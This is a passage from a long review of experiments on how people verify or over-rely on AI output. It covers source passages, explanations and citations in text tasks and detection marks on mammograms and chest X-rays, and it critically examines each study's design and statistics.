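Subtracting the second line from the first removes *r* and leaves *w* = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6. For the group with explanations, that is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.6. The same calculation for each group gives the following results per 100 answers, assuming exactly 30 are wrong.

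| | Full article | Three passages | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected (out of 70) | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Wrong answers accepted (out of 30) | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Total mistakes | 14 | 17 | 19 |
| Detection rate | 74% | 81% | 41% |

People with explanations missed about three times as many errors as people with passages, but they almost never rejected a right answer. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so these differences largely cancelled out. But a surgeon who rejects a correct statement about warfarin only loses a few minutes checking the record, while accepting a wrong one could make the patient lose a lot of blood.

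Accuracy becomes even more misleading when errors are rare. If people kept accepting right and wrong answers at these rates but only 5% of the answers were wrong, accuracy would be 95% with explanations, 90% with the full article and 84% with passages. Explanations would look best, even though reviewers using them would still miss six out of ten errors. Explanations overtake full articles once fewer than about 18% of answers are wrong. A hospital that chose a design by overall accuracy would therefore tend to pick the one that made surgeons accept the most answers, and this tendency would be stronger with a better AI system.

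### How much to blame the explanations

The researchers told participants in the explanation group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, they used the same model that had produced the answers and prompted it to "justify why this answer is appropriate". This made the task harder than the instructions suggested, because when an answer was wrong, participants were often reading a defence of it that they believed was an independent check.

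Sometimes the model explained, despite the prompt, why an answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. These explanations probably account for some of the errors this group caught. A model given an honest request to check the answers might well have helped more. The experiment came closer to testing persuasive explanations that readers can't compare with the source.

Irons and colleagues give a more general reason for the difference, based on research on automation. Software that finds information usually helps people, while software that also recommends a decision makes them less likely to notice its errors. People shown passages received only text that the software had found, while people shown explanations also received a recommended verdict. This reason fits the results, but the two conditions also differed in whether people read the article's own words, so the recommendation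 may not be the only cause.

People trusted all three kinds of help about equally, at 5.5 to 5.7 out of 7, but those who read explanations placed more trust in the AI that had produced the answers. People who trusted that AI more also accepted more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57), though trust may not have been the cause. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have accepted many answers and then concluded that the AI must be good.

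### What the passages left out

The search formula chose its three paragraphs by how closely they resembled the finished answer. GPT-OSS-20B had read the whole article, and nothing shows that it used those paragraphs. This matters little for the experiment, because the wrong answers were deliberately made up, but it means the good results for passages are evidence about supporting text, not about marks that faithfully show what a model used.

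This kind of search may also have made the planted errors easy to spot. For the answer "Alberta, Canada", the formula looks for paragraphs about the study's location that share words with that answer. If none of the three paragraphs mentions Alberta, a reader can be fairly sure something is wrong. If an error used the article's own words, such as by swapping the figures for before and after feeding, the search would bring up the right paragraph, but the reader would have to read it carefully to notice the error.

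People given passages also rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for people given the full article. Irons and colleagues speculate that people preferred to reject an answer when the passages weren't enough to confirm it. Such caution would be sensible, but it sends correct answers back for another check.

People had the most difficulty with answers that drew on several parts of an article. For locations and technologies, which are short facts, the three groups were about equally accurate. For threats, findings and recommendations, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.08 after a correction for multiple comparisons). This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs confirmation, but it makes sense because three paragraphs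 can confirm that pine martens threaten the capercaillie but not that a list of threats is complete.

An earlier experiment by Butcher, Zilka and colleagues (2024), which Irons and colleagues cite, had a similar result. People extracted information from documents faster with retrieved passages than by searching the full text, but they missed more of the key information. A surgeon who asks whether the patient is on warfarin faces the same risk, because the three best matches for "stopped on 3 March" may not include the note that the drug was restarted.

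### When reviewers can open the evidence

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checking experiment, found no such harm from explanations. Its 208 participants judged eight claims from professional fact-checking websites with advice from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. For each claim, they saw the model's verdict (true or false), its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that they could open with a click on the same screen. The researchers chose the claims so that half of the verdicts were wrong.

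There were three groups of participants. One received a verdict explanation, which summarised the evidence and related it to the verdict. Another received an uncertainty explanation, which described how agreements and conflicts in the evidence had affected the model's certainty. The third, a control group, saw only the verdict and the certainty restated as a sentence. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating the energy that went into building it. The verdict explanation cited a passage in the evidence stating that a windmill on a good site could repay that energy in three years or less.

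| | No explanation | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

None of the differences in the first two rows was statistically significant. People with explanations opened fewer documents but were not clearly more likely to use a wrong verdict. The researchers designed the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small one. The rise from 35.5% to 39.5% with verdict explanations may be due to chance or a modest increase in overreliance.

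The main difference from the CSIRO study is that everyone here could open the evidence. Irons and colleagues gave people an explanation instead of the article, while Warren and colleagues gave them an explanation along with the documents. The two results are compatible if explanations do harm mainly when readers have nothing to compare them with. Some participants described making that comparison. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

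Several other differences could have contributed, though:

- In the CSIRO study, people who doubted an answer had to call it incorrect. In the fact-checking study, they could choose "do more research", which commits them to much less.
- The fact-checking system displayed its certainty, and people used its verdict 62.6% of the time when certainty was above 50%, against 46.5% when it was below. The CSIRO system gave no such warning.
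- Half of the verdicts were wrong in one study and 30% of the answers in the other, so the fact-checkers had more reason to become suspicious.
- The fact-checking explanations quoted or summarised specific evidence, and the researchers edited them for structure and length. The CSIRO explanations went to participants as the model wrote them.

An experiment could separate these causes by giving CSIRO's participants both the article and the explanation. If detection rose from 41% to about the 74% people achieved with the article alone, access to the article would likely account for the difference. If detection stayed low, people must have read the explanation and skipped the article.

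The option to "do more research" also limits what the fact-checking study measured. Someone who chooses it may have noticed a specific mistake, or may just want more information. A surgeon given the same option might know that the warfarin date is wrong, or might only vaguely want to look again. The study therefore measures how often people avoided wrong advice, which is a good indicator of overreliance but overstates how often they detected errors.

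The researchers first asked participants to judge whether each claim was true. In trial sessions, participants often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation, since they could answer without them. So the researchers instead asked participants whether to use the AI's prediction, and limited them to five minutes per claim. These changes made the study a better test of how people treat AI advice, but they also excluded what may be the safest arrangement, in which the reviewer reads two short documents and decides for herself.

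### What readers took as a sign of quality

Warren and colleagues left out source names so that familiar ones wouldn't sway participants, and told them to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many participants complained about this. Some tried to guess the source from the formatting, the language and, most often, the presence of statistics. Numbers made a document seem more credible even when nobody could tell where the numbers came from. An AI system that chose its own quotations could exploit this by choosing passages with numbers.

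The study also found conflicting results on whether trust predicts behaviour. Across all 208 people, those who trusted the AI more followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43), but within each of the three groups the correlation was negative, from −0.17 to −0.35. Combining groups can reverse a correlation only if the groups differ considerably, and these groups differed little in trust or acceptance, so one set of figures is probably wrong. People who trusted the AI less relied more on the documents (a correlation of −0.29), and people who trusted it more relied more on the explanations (0.26).

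### Lower trust without more editing

PaperTrail, the interface for questions about scientific papers, lowered people's trust but had no measurable effect on what they did. Martin-Boyle and Brown tested it with 26 researchers and engineers from NASA. Each edited two AI-drafted texts of about 300 words, one comparing four papers on Mars exploration and the other defending one of those papers against critics. They used PaperTrail for one text and an ordinary citation interface for the other, where clicking a highlighted sentence showed the matching source text. Both interfaces marked evidence, so the experiment had no condition without marks.

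| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft kept (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability score | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Only the differences in trust and usability were statistically significant. People became more wary when they saw which claims lacked support and which claims in the papers the answer had left out, but they changed no more of the draft than before.

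The measure of editing can't show whether they fixed any errors. It counts the words that a person added, deleted or replaced, ignoring common words such as "the", and divides by the length of the longer version:

share kept = 1 − (number of word changes / number of words in the longer version)

If a draft has 180 words that count toward the reliance score and a person corrects one false number, the score is 1 − 1/180, or 0.994. Someone who rewrites half the draft for style but leaves the false number in place scores about 0.5. By this measure, the person who corrected the error relied on the AI almost completely.

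The conditions also made careful work difficult. Participants were advised to spend about 20 minutes on each text, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant wrote that "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Another asked a few questions to check the responses but made no edits. Others found the three panels cluttered on a laptop. Martin-Boyle and Brown excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because slow responses had kept them from engaging with the system, so the remaining 26 may have been more patient than average.

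It is also unclear whether the loss of trust was justified, because the researchers didn't count the errors in the AI's answers. In tests on two collections of scientific text, PaperTrail's software for extracting claims found 62% and 88% of the claims it should have found. A claim it fails to extract from a paper can't appear in the list of omissions, so a short list could wrongly reassure a reader.

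With ordinary citations, people who trusted the AI more also kept more of its draft (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, the correlation was 0.06. The researchers suggest that the detailed marks broke the link between general trust and reliance. If so, people may have been judging the text on its merits, which would be a benefit. But with 26 participants, both correlations are very uncertain, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

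### Where to put the sources

The layout of citations affects how people look at sources, even when the sources are the same. He and Liu (2026) compared four layouts in *Seeing to Think?* by asking 372 people to write short essays on a policy question, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care. A chatbot from the search company Perplexity answered their questions with citations. Each participant had to send at least four messages and cite at least four sources.

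The layouts differed in whether source details were visible from the start and whether they appeared close to the citation. "Time reading" in the table is the time people spent on sources they had clicked to open.

| Layout | Details visible from the start | Details near the citation | Source cards hovered over | Time reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | No | No | 5.5 | 69 s |
| Hover card | No | Yes | 6.2 | 23 s |
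| Footer | Yes | No | 26.0 | 41 s |
| Aligned sidebar | Yes | Yes | 33.1 | 52 s |

The number of hovers was a poor guide to reading time. The sidebar led to six times as many hovers as the collapsible list, but people with the list spent the longest reading. Some of the hovers were probably accidental, since it is hard to move the pointer across a sidebar full of cards without touching one. The hover card led to the least reading, perhaps because its preview satisfied people who would otherwise have opened the page. A few heavy readers also affected these averages. For the list, the standard deviation of reading time was 136 seconds, about twice the average.

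The layouts also affected the order in which people worked. With hover cards, they often inserted a citation and went straight back to writing. With the sidebar, they more often went from writing to looking at sources, which He and Liu interpret as checking while drafting. They could equally have been looking for something to cite, since the task required four citations. All four groups averaged between 5.4 and 5.5 citations per person.

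He and Liu used an AI model to score the essays for skills such as combining sources and weighing evidence. Essays by people with the sidebar scored better as the chatbot displayed more citations, while scores for the other layouts mostly stayed flat or fell. With few citations, the sidebar did worse than the collapsible list. The published coefficients for the overall score put the crossover at roughly 18 citations:

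difference between sidebar and list = −0.36 + 0.02 × number of citations

The average participant saw about 26 citations, so the benefit in a typical session was small. He and Liu suggest that the sidebar acts as external memory, which is more useful when people have many sources to track. That is plausible, but they randomized only the layouts. The number of citations depended on what people asked and how long they continued, so the essays with many citations came partly from more persistent people. Persistence alone wouldn't explain why only the sidebar group benefited, but a few unusually long sessions in one group could.

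The scores are also weak evidence of how well people checked the chatbot against the sources. The essays averaged 119 to 135 words, and a writer can combine five sources neatly without noticing that one contradicts the chatbot. The experiment planted no errors and didn't record whether people found any, so it offers no evidence about which layout would help a surgeon detect a wrong summary.

Layout had no significant effect on trust. He and Liu see this as good news because it suggests designers can make sources more prominent without putting people off. But layout may still affect trust in ways the study didn't detect, and people found the sidebar less useful when it contained few sources. If trust stays the same whether or not people look at the evidence, trust is also a poor measure of whether they looked.

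### Random citations and trust

Citations can raise trust even when they are unrelated to the answer. In March 2024, Ding and colleagues had 303 people each ask GPT-4 ten of their own questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Software found the citations by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer. Some participants instead saw links from other people's questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about tax.

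People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though they trusted random citations less than relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The effect of random citations is the most worrying result, because those citations provided no evidence. A hospital that surveyed its surgeons about trust could find an improvement even if the citations were useless.

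The evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears from the reported statistics. The comparison of zero, one and five citations treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, but each participant gave ten ratings and always saw the same number of citations, so a very trusting participant was counted ten times. Answers with citations also took slightly longer to appear, which might have made them seem more carefully considered.

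Participants checked a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%), and they gave those answers lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that trust decreased when participants checked citations, which sounds as though checking caused the decrease. But they predicted the result from the idea that trusting something means not monitoring it, which implies that doubt leads people to check.

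Checking citations could be linked to lower trust in several ways. Someone who finds an answer suspicious is more likely to inspect its citation and to give it a low rating. Checking could also lower trust, because moving the mouse over a citation displayed its web address. A person who asked about the moon and saw the address of a tax guide had good reason to lower the rating. The analysis allowed for random citations being less trusted in general, but that doesn't rule out a larger drop among people who discovered the mismatch. Difficult questions could also lead to both more checking and lower trust.

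A better test would decide at random which citations people open, for example by displaying the source automatically for half of the answers, and then compare the ratings. If checking lowers trust only in answers with random citations, people are responding to bad evidence as they should. If it also lowers trust in answers with good citations, checking may itself make people suspicious. Asking for a rating before and after each check would help separate doubts people already had from doubts the source raised.

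### How often people check

In Ding's experiment, people checked about one answer in ten. In the fact-checking study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Warren and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in which people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Answers with sources were still associated with less overreliance in that experiment, but Kim's team had selected accurate, high-quality sources.

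Part of the difference is convenience, because the fact-checkers could open the documents without leaving the page. They also had little to do besides judge claims, whereas Ding's participants were paid to ask ten questions and rate the answers, and had little at stake if an answer was wrong. A surgeon has a much stronger reason to check but much less time to do it.

These rates affect how to interpret the CSIRO results, because Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which people hadn't opened enough of the supporting information, and replaced participants who repeatedly opened too little. That was reasonable for comparing kinds of evidence, but it means the 81% detection rate for passages applies to people who looked at them. If reviewers opened the passages for one answer in ten and accepted the rest unread, they would catch about 8% of the errors. A hospital could gain more by getting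 surgeons to open the evidence than by improving the choice of passages.

### Lay participants, short texts and planted errors

Most of these participants were members of the public paid to do a task online. Irons and colleagues expect that professional data curators might be less willing to accept an AI's explanation. Professionals would also know more about the subject, so they could recognise some errors without any marks. However, expertise may not make up for a lack of time. The NASA participants kept three quarters of drafts that one of them compared to the work of "an eighth grader".

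The texts were also short. A person could search the full CSIRO article in 46 seconds, while the surgeon would need more than an hour to search a 40-page record. Passages would save her far more time than they saved the participants, but the three best matches would cover a much smaller part of the source. Warren and colleagues warn that people reading longer or more complex documents may not be as alert to evidence taken out of context as their participants were.

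Errors were also much more common than they would be in a system that a hospital had approved. Reviewers have a reason to keep checking when they find a mistake in every third answer, but they may stop after seeing 200 correct summaries. None of these experiments could test whether they do, because each participant judged at most 15 answers.

Finally, the planted errors were false statements, such as "Alberta, Canada", which one sentence in the article can disprove. The warfarin summary is true and misleads only by omission. An experiment could test whether surgeons notice such omissions. It would give them records in which a later entry restarts a drug, along with accurate summaries and marks that leave out the restart, and count how many notice it before deciding whether to operate.

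## Reader studies with marked medical images

Research on marked medical images has tested both trained professionals and members of the public. It goes back much further than the experiments with text because detection software has marked mammograms (X-rays of the breast) for decades. Breast screening also suits this research, since radiologists read thousands of similar images a year and later tests reveal many of the cancers they missed.

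The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection software for mammograms in the late 1990s, when researchers had hardly studied how its marks affect radiologists' decisions. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, put the cost at more than $400 million a year and describe mixed results. Some studies found that the software helped radiologists detect early cancers. Others found little benefit, or found that radiologists read mammograms less accurately with it and missed more of the cancers it left unmarked.

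### Marks and recalls in 2008

Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, examined how eight readers at two British screening centres responded to marks. The mammograms were from 1996, so the researchers already knew which women had cancer at the time or developed it later. Readers first examined each mammogram without the marks and noted anything abnormal, then looked at the marks and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

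| Woman | Marks on the mammogram | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | On the cancer | 97 of 119 (82%) |
| Cancer | Only in the wrong place | 21 of 85 (25%) |
| Cancer | None | 8 of 108 (7%) |
| No cancer | At least one | 40 of 555 (7%) |
| No cancer | None | 5 of 306 (2%) |

Readers recalled 82% of the women whose cancer had a mark on it and 15% of the other women with cancer (29 of 193). Gilbert and colleagues describe all 193 as having a mark in the wrong place, but their counts show that 108 had no mark. As the table shows, readers recalled women with a misplaced mark more than three times as often as women with no mark.

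Readers also recalled women with larger marks more often, even when the women were healthy. Among healthy women with a mark for a mass (a lump), readers recalled 10% of those whose largest mark was big and 5% of those whose largest mark was small. For calcifications, which are specks of calcium that can indicate cancer, the rates were 45% and 3%, though only 11 healthy women had a big mark of this kind.

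The study can't show that the marks caused the recalls. The software drew a larger mark when it calculated a higher probability of cancer, and a shadow that the software rates as suspicious will often look suspicious to a radiologist too. The readers had also noted their own findings before they saw any marks, so they might have recalled many of the same women anyway.

The researchers' method of classifying marks adds to the problem, because they counted a mark as correctly placed only if they could see at least minimal signs of cancer there. Many of the cancers were found years after the mammogram, and some of those mammograms may have shown no sign of cancer. The software correctly marked 94% of the cancers that radiologists had detected in 1996, but only 17% of those detected later. The difference between 82% and 15% therefore partly reflects whether the cancer was visible. A fair test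 would show readers the same mammogram with and without a mark, or with marks of different sizes around the same shadow.

### Where radiologists look

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which three radiologists read the same 180 chest X-rays twice, once with boxes marking possible lesions and once without. The researchers recorded the radiologists' eye movements. A single lesion (a nodule or mass) appeared in 120 of the images, and the other 60 had none. The researchers placed the boxes by hand to imitate software that is right 80% of the time. They boxed 96 of the lesions correctly and left 24 unboxed. They also added a false box to 12 of the images with an unboxed lesion and to 12 of the images with no lesion.

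With a correct box, the radiologists first looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and then spent 1.3 seconds longer on it. They spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. So the boxes seem to have led the radiologists to the lesion quickly without stopping them from looking elsewhere.

However, all three radiologists read the images with boxes first, and without boxes at least two weeks later. People usually get faster with practice, so the extra 4.9 seconds may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the task, and a longer reading naturally covers more of the lungs. The earlier first look is the most convincing of these results because practice can't easily explain it. Practice should have helped the radiologists in the second session, when they had no boxes.

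The eye-movement results also come only from images with a correct box. To see what happened on the others, one has to look at the radiologists' answers. The published percentages imply the following counts, with the session without boxes first in each cell:

| | Correctly boxed lesions found (of 96) | Other lesions found (of 24) | Healthy images judged healthy (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 67 → 80 | 14 → 17 | 57 → 46 |
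| Radiologist 2 | 79 → 95 | 16 → 2 | 38 → 49 |
| Radiologist 3 | 61 → 82 | 11 → 13 | 58 → 52 |

All three radiologists found more of the boxed lesions. But Radiologist 2 found only 2 of the 24 lesions without a correct box, after finding 16 of them when the images had no boxes. This drop does not show up in the overall detection rate, which rose from 79% to 81% because the gains on boxed lesions outweighed the losses on the rest. Lack of practice is an unlikely cause of the drop, since the same radiologist found nearly every boxed lesion in the same session.

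Radiologist 2 was also the fastest, with a median of 5.2 seconds per correctly boxed image, compared with 14.6 and 13.2 for the other two. Three radiologists are too few to show how common this pattern is or whether it is related to speed. Still, one of the three missed nearly all the unboxed lesions, which are the imaging equivalent of the unmarked warfarin entry of 9 March.

The drop in correct answers on healthy images is harder to interpret. In the first session, Radiologist 1 correctly judged 35 of the 48 healthy images that had no false box, compared with 45 in the second. Since no box could have misled the radiologist on those images, the order of the sessions may explain the difference.

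### Mammograms and coverage

A larger study of mammograms found that coverage fell when radiologists had AI support. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 breast-screening radiologists from 10 institutions read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without commercial AI software.

| Effect of the marks | Chest X-rays (correct boxes only) | Mammograms |
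|---|---|---|
| First look at the lesion | 1.3 s earlier | 3.4 s → 3.8 s, possibly chance |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 1.3 s longer | 4.4 s → 5.4 s |
| Total reading time | 4.9 s longer | 29.4 s → 30.8 s, possibly chance |
| Area covered | 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs | 11.1% → 9.5% of the breast |

Radiologists in these studies spent longer on a lesion when it was marked. The results for coverage differed, but coverage was also measured differently. Matsumoto and colleagues counted every part of the lungs that the gaze passed over or near. Gommers and colleagues counted only the areas around fixations, the points where the eyes come to rest. A radiologist whose eyes sweep across more of the image but rest in fewer places would score higher on the first measure and lower on the second. The fixed order of sessions could also have raised coverage in the chest study.

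The marks also differed. Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* says the mammography software marked calcifications with diamonds and soft-tissue lesions with circles, and showed coloured risk scores. Each region's score ran from 1 to 100, so a radiologist could tell a strong suspicion from a weak one. The boxes on the chest X-rays gave no such information.

The radiologists in Gommers's study were more accurate with the software. Their area under the curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This common measure of accuracy is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy woman. The share of cancers detected also rose, from 81.7% to 87.2%, but the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

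Gommers and colleagues interpret the lower coverage as a more efficient search. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that they also raised the possibility of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement. Radiologists who look at less of the breast may be skipping only healthy tissue, or they may also be skipping unmarked cancers, and averages don't show which. Testing this would require separate detection rates for marked and unmarked cancers, since a single overall rate can hide a reader like Radiologist 2.

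Marks don't always slow reading down. *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* (2021) found that radiologists took 36 seconds instead of 41 to read a breast tomosynthesis examination, a three-dimensional kind of mammogram, when they had AI support. They saved the most time, about 30%, on examinations that the software rated least suspicious. In the chest study, the extra 4.9 seconds came only from images with a boxed lesion, where a radiologist has something to examine. Boxes could therefore slow those readings but still save time over a whole day, when most images are normal.

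### When the marks appear

A reader can see marks from the start, ask for them, or see them only after searching the image without them. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) compared these options in two experiments with 20 people each. The participants had no medical training and an average age of 19. They learned to recognise four cancers, which Kunar had pasted into healthy mammograms, and then searched 1,000 images under each of two conditions.

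One image in ten contained a cancer. A red box surrounded 60 of the 100 cancers, another 20 had a box in the wrong place, and the last 20 had no box. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box. A miss is a cancer that the participant didn't report, and a false alarm is a report of cancer in a healthy image.

| Experiment | Marks | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From the start | 26% | 30% |
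| 1 | On request, after an initial answer | 32% | 17% |
| 2 | From the start | 29% | No significant difference from marks shown later |
| 2 | Always, after an initial answer | 21% | No significant difference from marks shown at the start |

People asked for the marks on only 34% of images. They asked slightly more often when there was a cancer (40%) than when there wasn't (35%), but the difference could be due to chance, so they don't seem to have asked mainly when they needed help. When they did ask, they missed about as many cancers as when marks appeared automatically, and false boxes caused more false alarms. The overall rate of false alarms was therefore low mainly because people didn't see most of the false boxes.

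People often don't use optional marks, just as participants in Ding's experiment checked optional citations for only about one answer in ten. But carelessness may partly explain the low use of marks. One person responded to most images in under a fifth of a second, too fast to have searched them, and Kunar excluded that person's data. She also discarded 14% of the remaining data because the answers were too fast or too slow. In the second experiment, she encouraged people to take their time and discarded only 1%. Comparing marks on request (32% missed) with marks after a search (21%) therefore mixes the effect of when the marks appeared with the effect of participants being more careful.

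In the second experiment, showing marks after the initial answer reduced misses from 29% to 21%. People didn't search the image again when the marks appeared. They took about 1.3 seconds to give their first answer but only half a second for the second. Kunar suggests that they trusted the software to have found something they had overlooked. Participants only had to report whether there was a cancer, not where it was, so someone who changed their answer to "cancer" because of a misplaced box still got credit for finding it. In a hospital, relying on that box could lead a doctor to examine healthy tissue.

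However, when the box was correct, people missed 11% of cancers if they saw it later, compared with 6% if they saw it from the start. Kunar attributes this to confirmation bias, saying that people who had already judged an image healthy dismissed evidence against their answer.

She recommends showing marks after the reader's own search in all clinical settings, but the advantage depends on how often the marks are right. Suppose the published rates are averages over all 100 cancers. Later marks added 5 percentage points to the miss rate for the 60 correctly boxed cancers and lowered the overall rate by 8 points. They must then have lowered the rate for the other 40 by about 27.5 points:

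0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 27.5 = −8

As the software improves, more cancers fall in the group where showing marks later does harm. If the effects stayed the same size, the two arrangements would miss equally many cancers when the software marked about 85% of them correctly. (The figure is about 74% if the published rates give equal weight to the three kinds of cancer image.) Above that point, showing marks from the start would result in fewer missed cancers. But people might rely more heavily on better software, which would change the calculation. A hospital should therefore not assume that one order is always safer.

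Professionals may also search differently when they know that marks are coming. Kunar reports that American rules required radiologists to search the image without marks before turning them on. But she cites an eye-tracking experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image during this first search than when they had no software, as if they were relying on the marks to catch what they missed. In a study by Hupse and colleagues, readers did better with marks on request, though cancers were much more common in the study's images than in real screening. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Gommers's team has begun further studies of whether AI information should appear immediately or on request.

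### Warnings about the marks

A warning might help if people trust marks too much. Kunar and Watson (2023) tested this in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, which reports three experiments with 40 untrained people each. In each experiment, half the participants read a message about the benefits of the marks and half read one about their dangers.

In the first experiment, the warning that people were likely to miss a cancer if they used the marks incorrectly made no measurable difference. In the second, the warning said that the marks were often wrong and told people to ignore them. Compared with people who had read that the marks were accurate and should be used, this group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms when a healthy image had a box. They did not miss more of the correctly boxed cancers, so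 they evidently still paid attention to the boxes.

Half the images in that experiment contained a cancer. In the third experiment, only one in ten did, and the strong warning no longer reduced misses, though it still reduced false alarms. This is discouraging for screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. When cancers are rare, people tend to stop searching early and demand more evidence before reporting one, and a warning about the marks apparently does little to change either habit.

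The experiments also had no group that read a neutral message, so the benefit of the strong warning might be partly due to the other group's instructions, which encouraged people to rely on the marks. Hospitals would also find the warning awkward to use, since buying the software makes little sense if radiologists are told to ignore it.

### Stating how accurate the marks are

A more moderate approach is to say how often the marks are right. Kunar, Montana and Watson tested this with about 640 people recruited online. Each searched 200 mammograms, 12 of which had a cancer. Six of the seven groups saw boxes that correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, and three of these groups knew the figure in advance. The seventh group saw no boxes.

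Knowing the software's accuracy didn't change how many cancers people missed. It increased false alarms when the boxes marked 33% or 67% of the cancers, but not when they marked 83%. Kunar and colleagues conclude that transparency can impair decisions, possibly because it leads people to trust the software too much.

However, they told people the share of cancers that had a correct box, which is different from the chance that a given box contains a cancer. Their design included 47 boxes on healthy images in every group that saw boxes:

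| Figure that people read | Boxes shown | Boxes on a cancer | Chance that a box is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 55 | 4 | 7% |
| 67% | 57 | 8 | 14% |
| 83% | 58 | 10 | 17% |

Someone who sees a box needs the figure in the last column, which is the chance that the box contains cancer. They could easily mistake the figure they were shown for that chance, and anyone who read "67%" this way would raise far too many false alarms. But this can't fully explain the results, because 83% would have been misleading too and had no effect. A good test would give one group the figure in the last column, which can be very low for rare diseases even when the software is good.

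People who knew the software's accuracy raised about as many false alarms as people who saw no boxes. Only the group that wasn't told its boxes marked 33% of cancers clearly differed, and it raised fewer. Another possible explanation is that this group took the absence of a box as a sign that the image was healthy, while people who knew how poor the software was did not. Kunar and colleagues also think people who knew about low accuracy may have ignored the marks. If so, telling people the accuracy removed a benefit of the marks but left them no worse off than if they had worked without the software.

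None of the six groups with boxes missed significantly fewer cancers than the group without them, even at 83% accuracy. Each person saw only 12 cancers, so the experiment measured misses much less precisely than false alarms.

### A message instead of a box

A red box attracts the eye and can cover part of the image, so the box itself might cause the overreliance. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the box with a short text message beside the mammogram, such as "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". Some participants saw a message only when the software suspected cancer. Others saw one with every image, including "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". The messages were right for two thirds of the images.

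People still relied on the software when it was wrong, even though text beside an image doesn't direct the eye to any part of it. The marks in the other experiments must therefore have influenced people's judgement as well as their gaze. People missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only for suspected cancers. An explicit "Cancer Absent" encourages a reader to stop looking more strongly than a blank space does.

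### Annotated X-rays with only correct advice

The timing and warning experiments used people without medical training, who may depend on marks more than doctors do. Two larger experiments tested physicians.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, asked 222 physicians to diagnose eight chest X-rays with the help of written advice. Only some of the X-rays had an annotation showing where the proposed condition was. The researchers also labeled the advice as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Annotations improved accuracy by 5.7% for physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could be due to chance, though annotations seemed to help them considerably on the hardest case.

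All the advice in the study was correct, so a physician could have got every diagnosis right by accepting it without looking at the X-rays. The study therefore can't distinguish better reading from greater willingness to accept advice. It shows that annotations can help non-specialists who receive correct advice, but it doesn't measure overreliance, which would require some wrong advice. It also can't show whether annotations cause false alarms, because the only normal X-ray had nothing to annotate and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

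The physicians' ratings are consistent with the worries about citations. Non-specialists rated the same advice as better when it came with an annotation. Radiologists were more confident in their diagnosis when they thought the advice came from an AI.

### Boxes with correct and incorrect advice

In a randomised experiment in 2022, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays. They first saw each X-ray without advice and then received advice from what they believed was an AI tool. The advice was right for six cases and wrong for two, chosen at random. For half the physicians, boxes on the X-ray showed the regions behind the advice. The others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, taken from the images on which the tool had supposedly trained.

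| Physicians' accuracy | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

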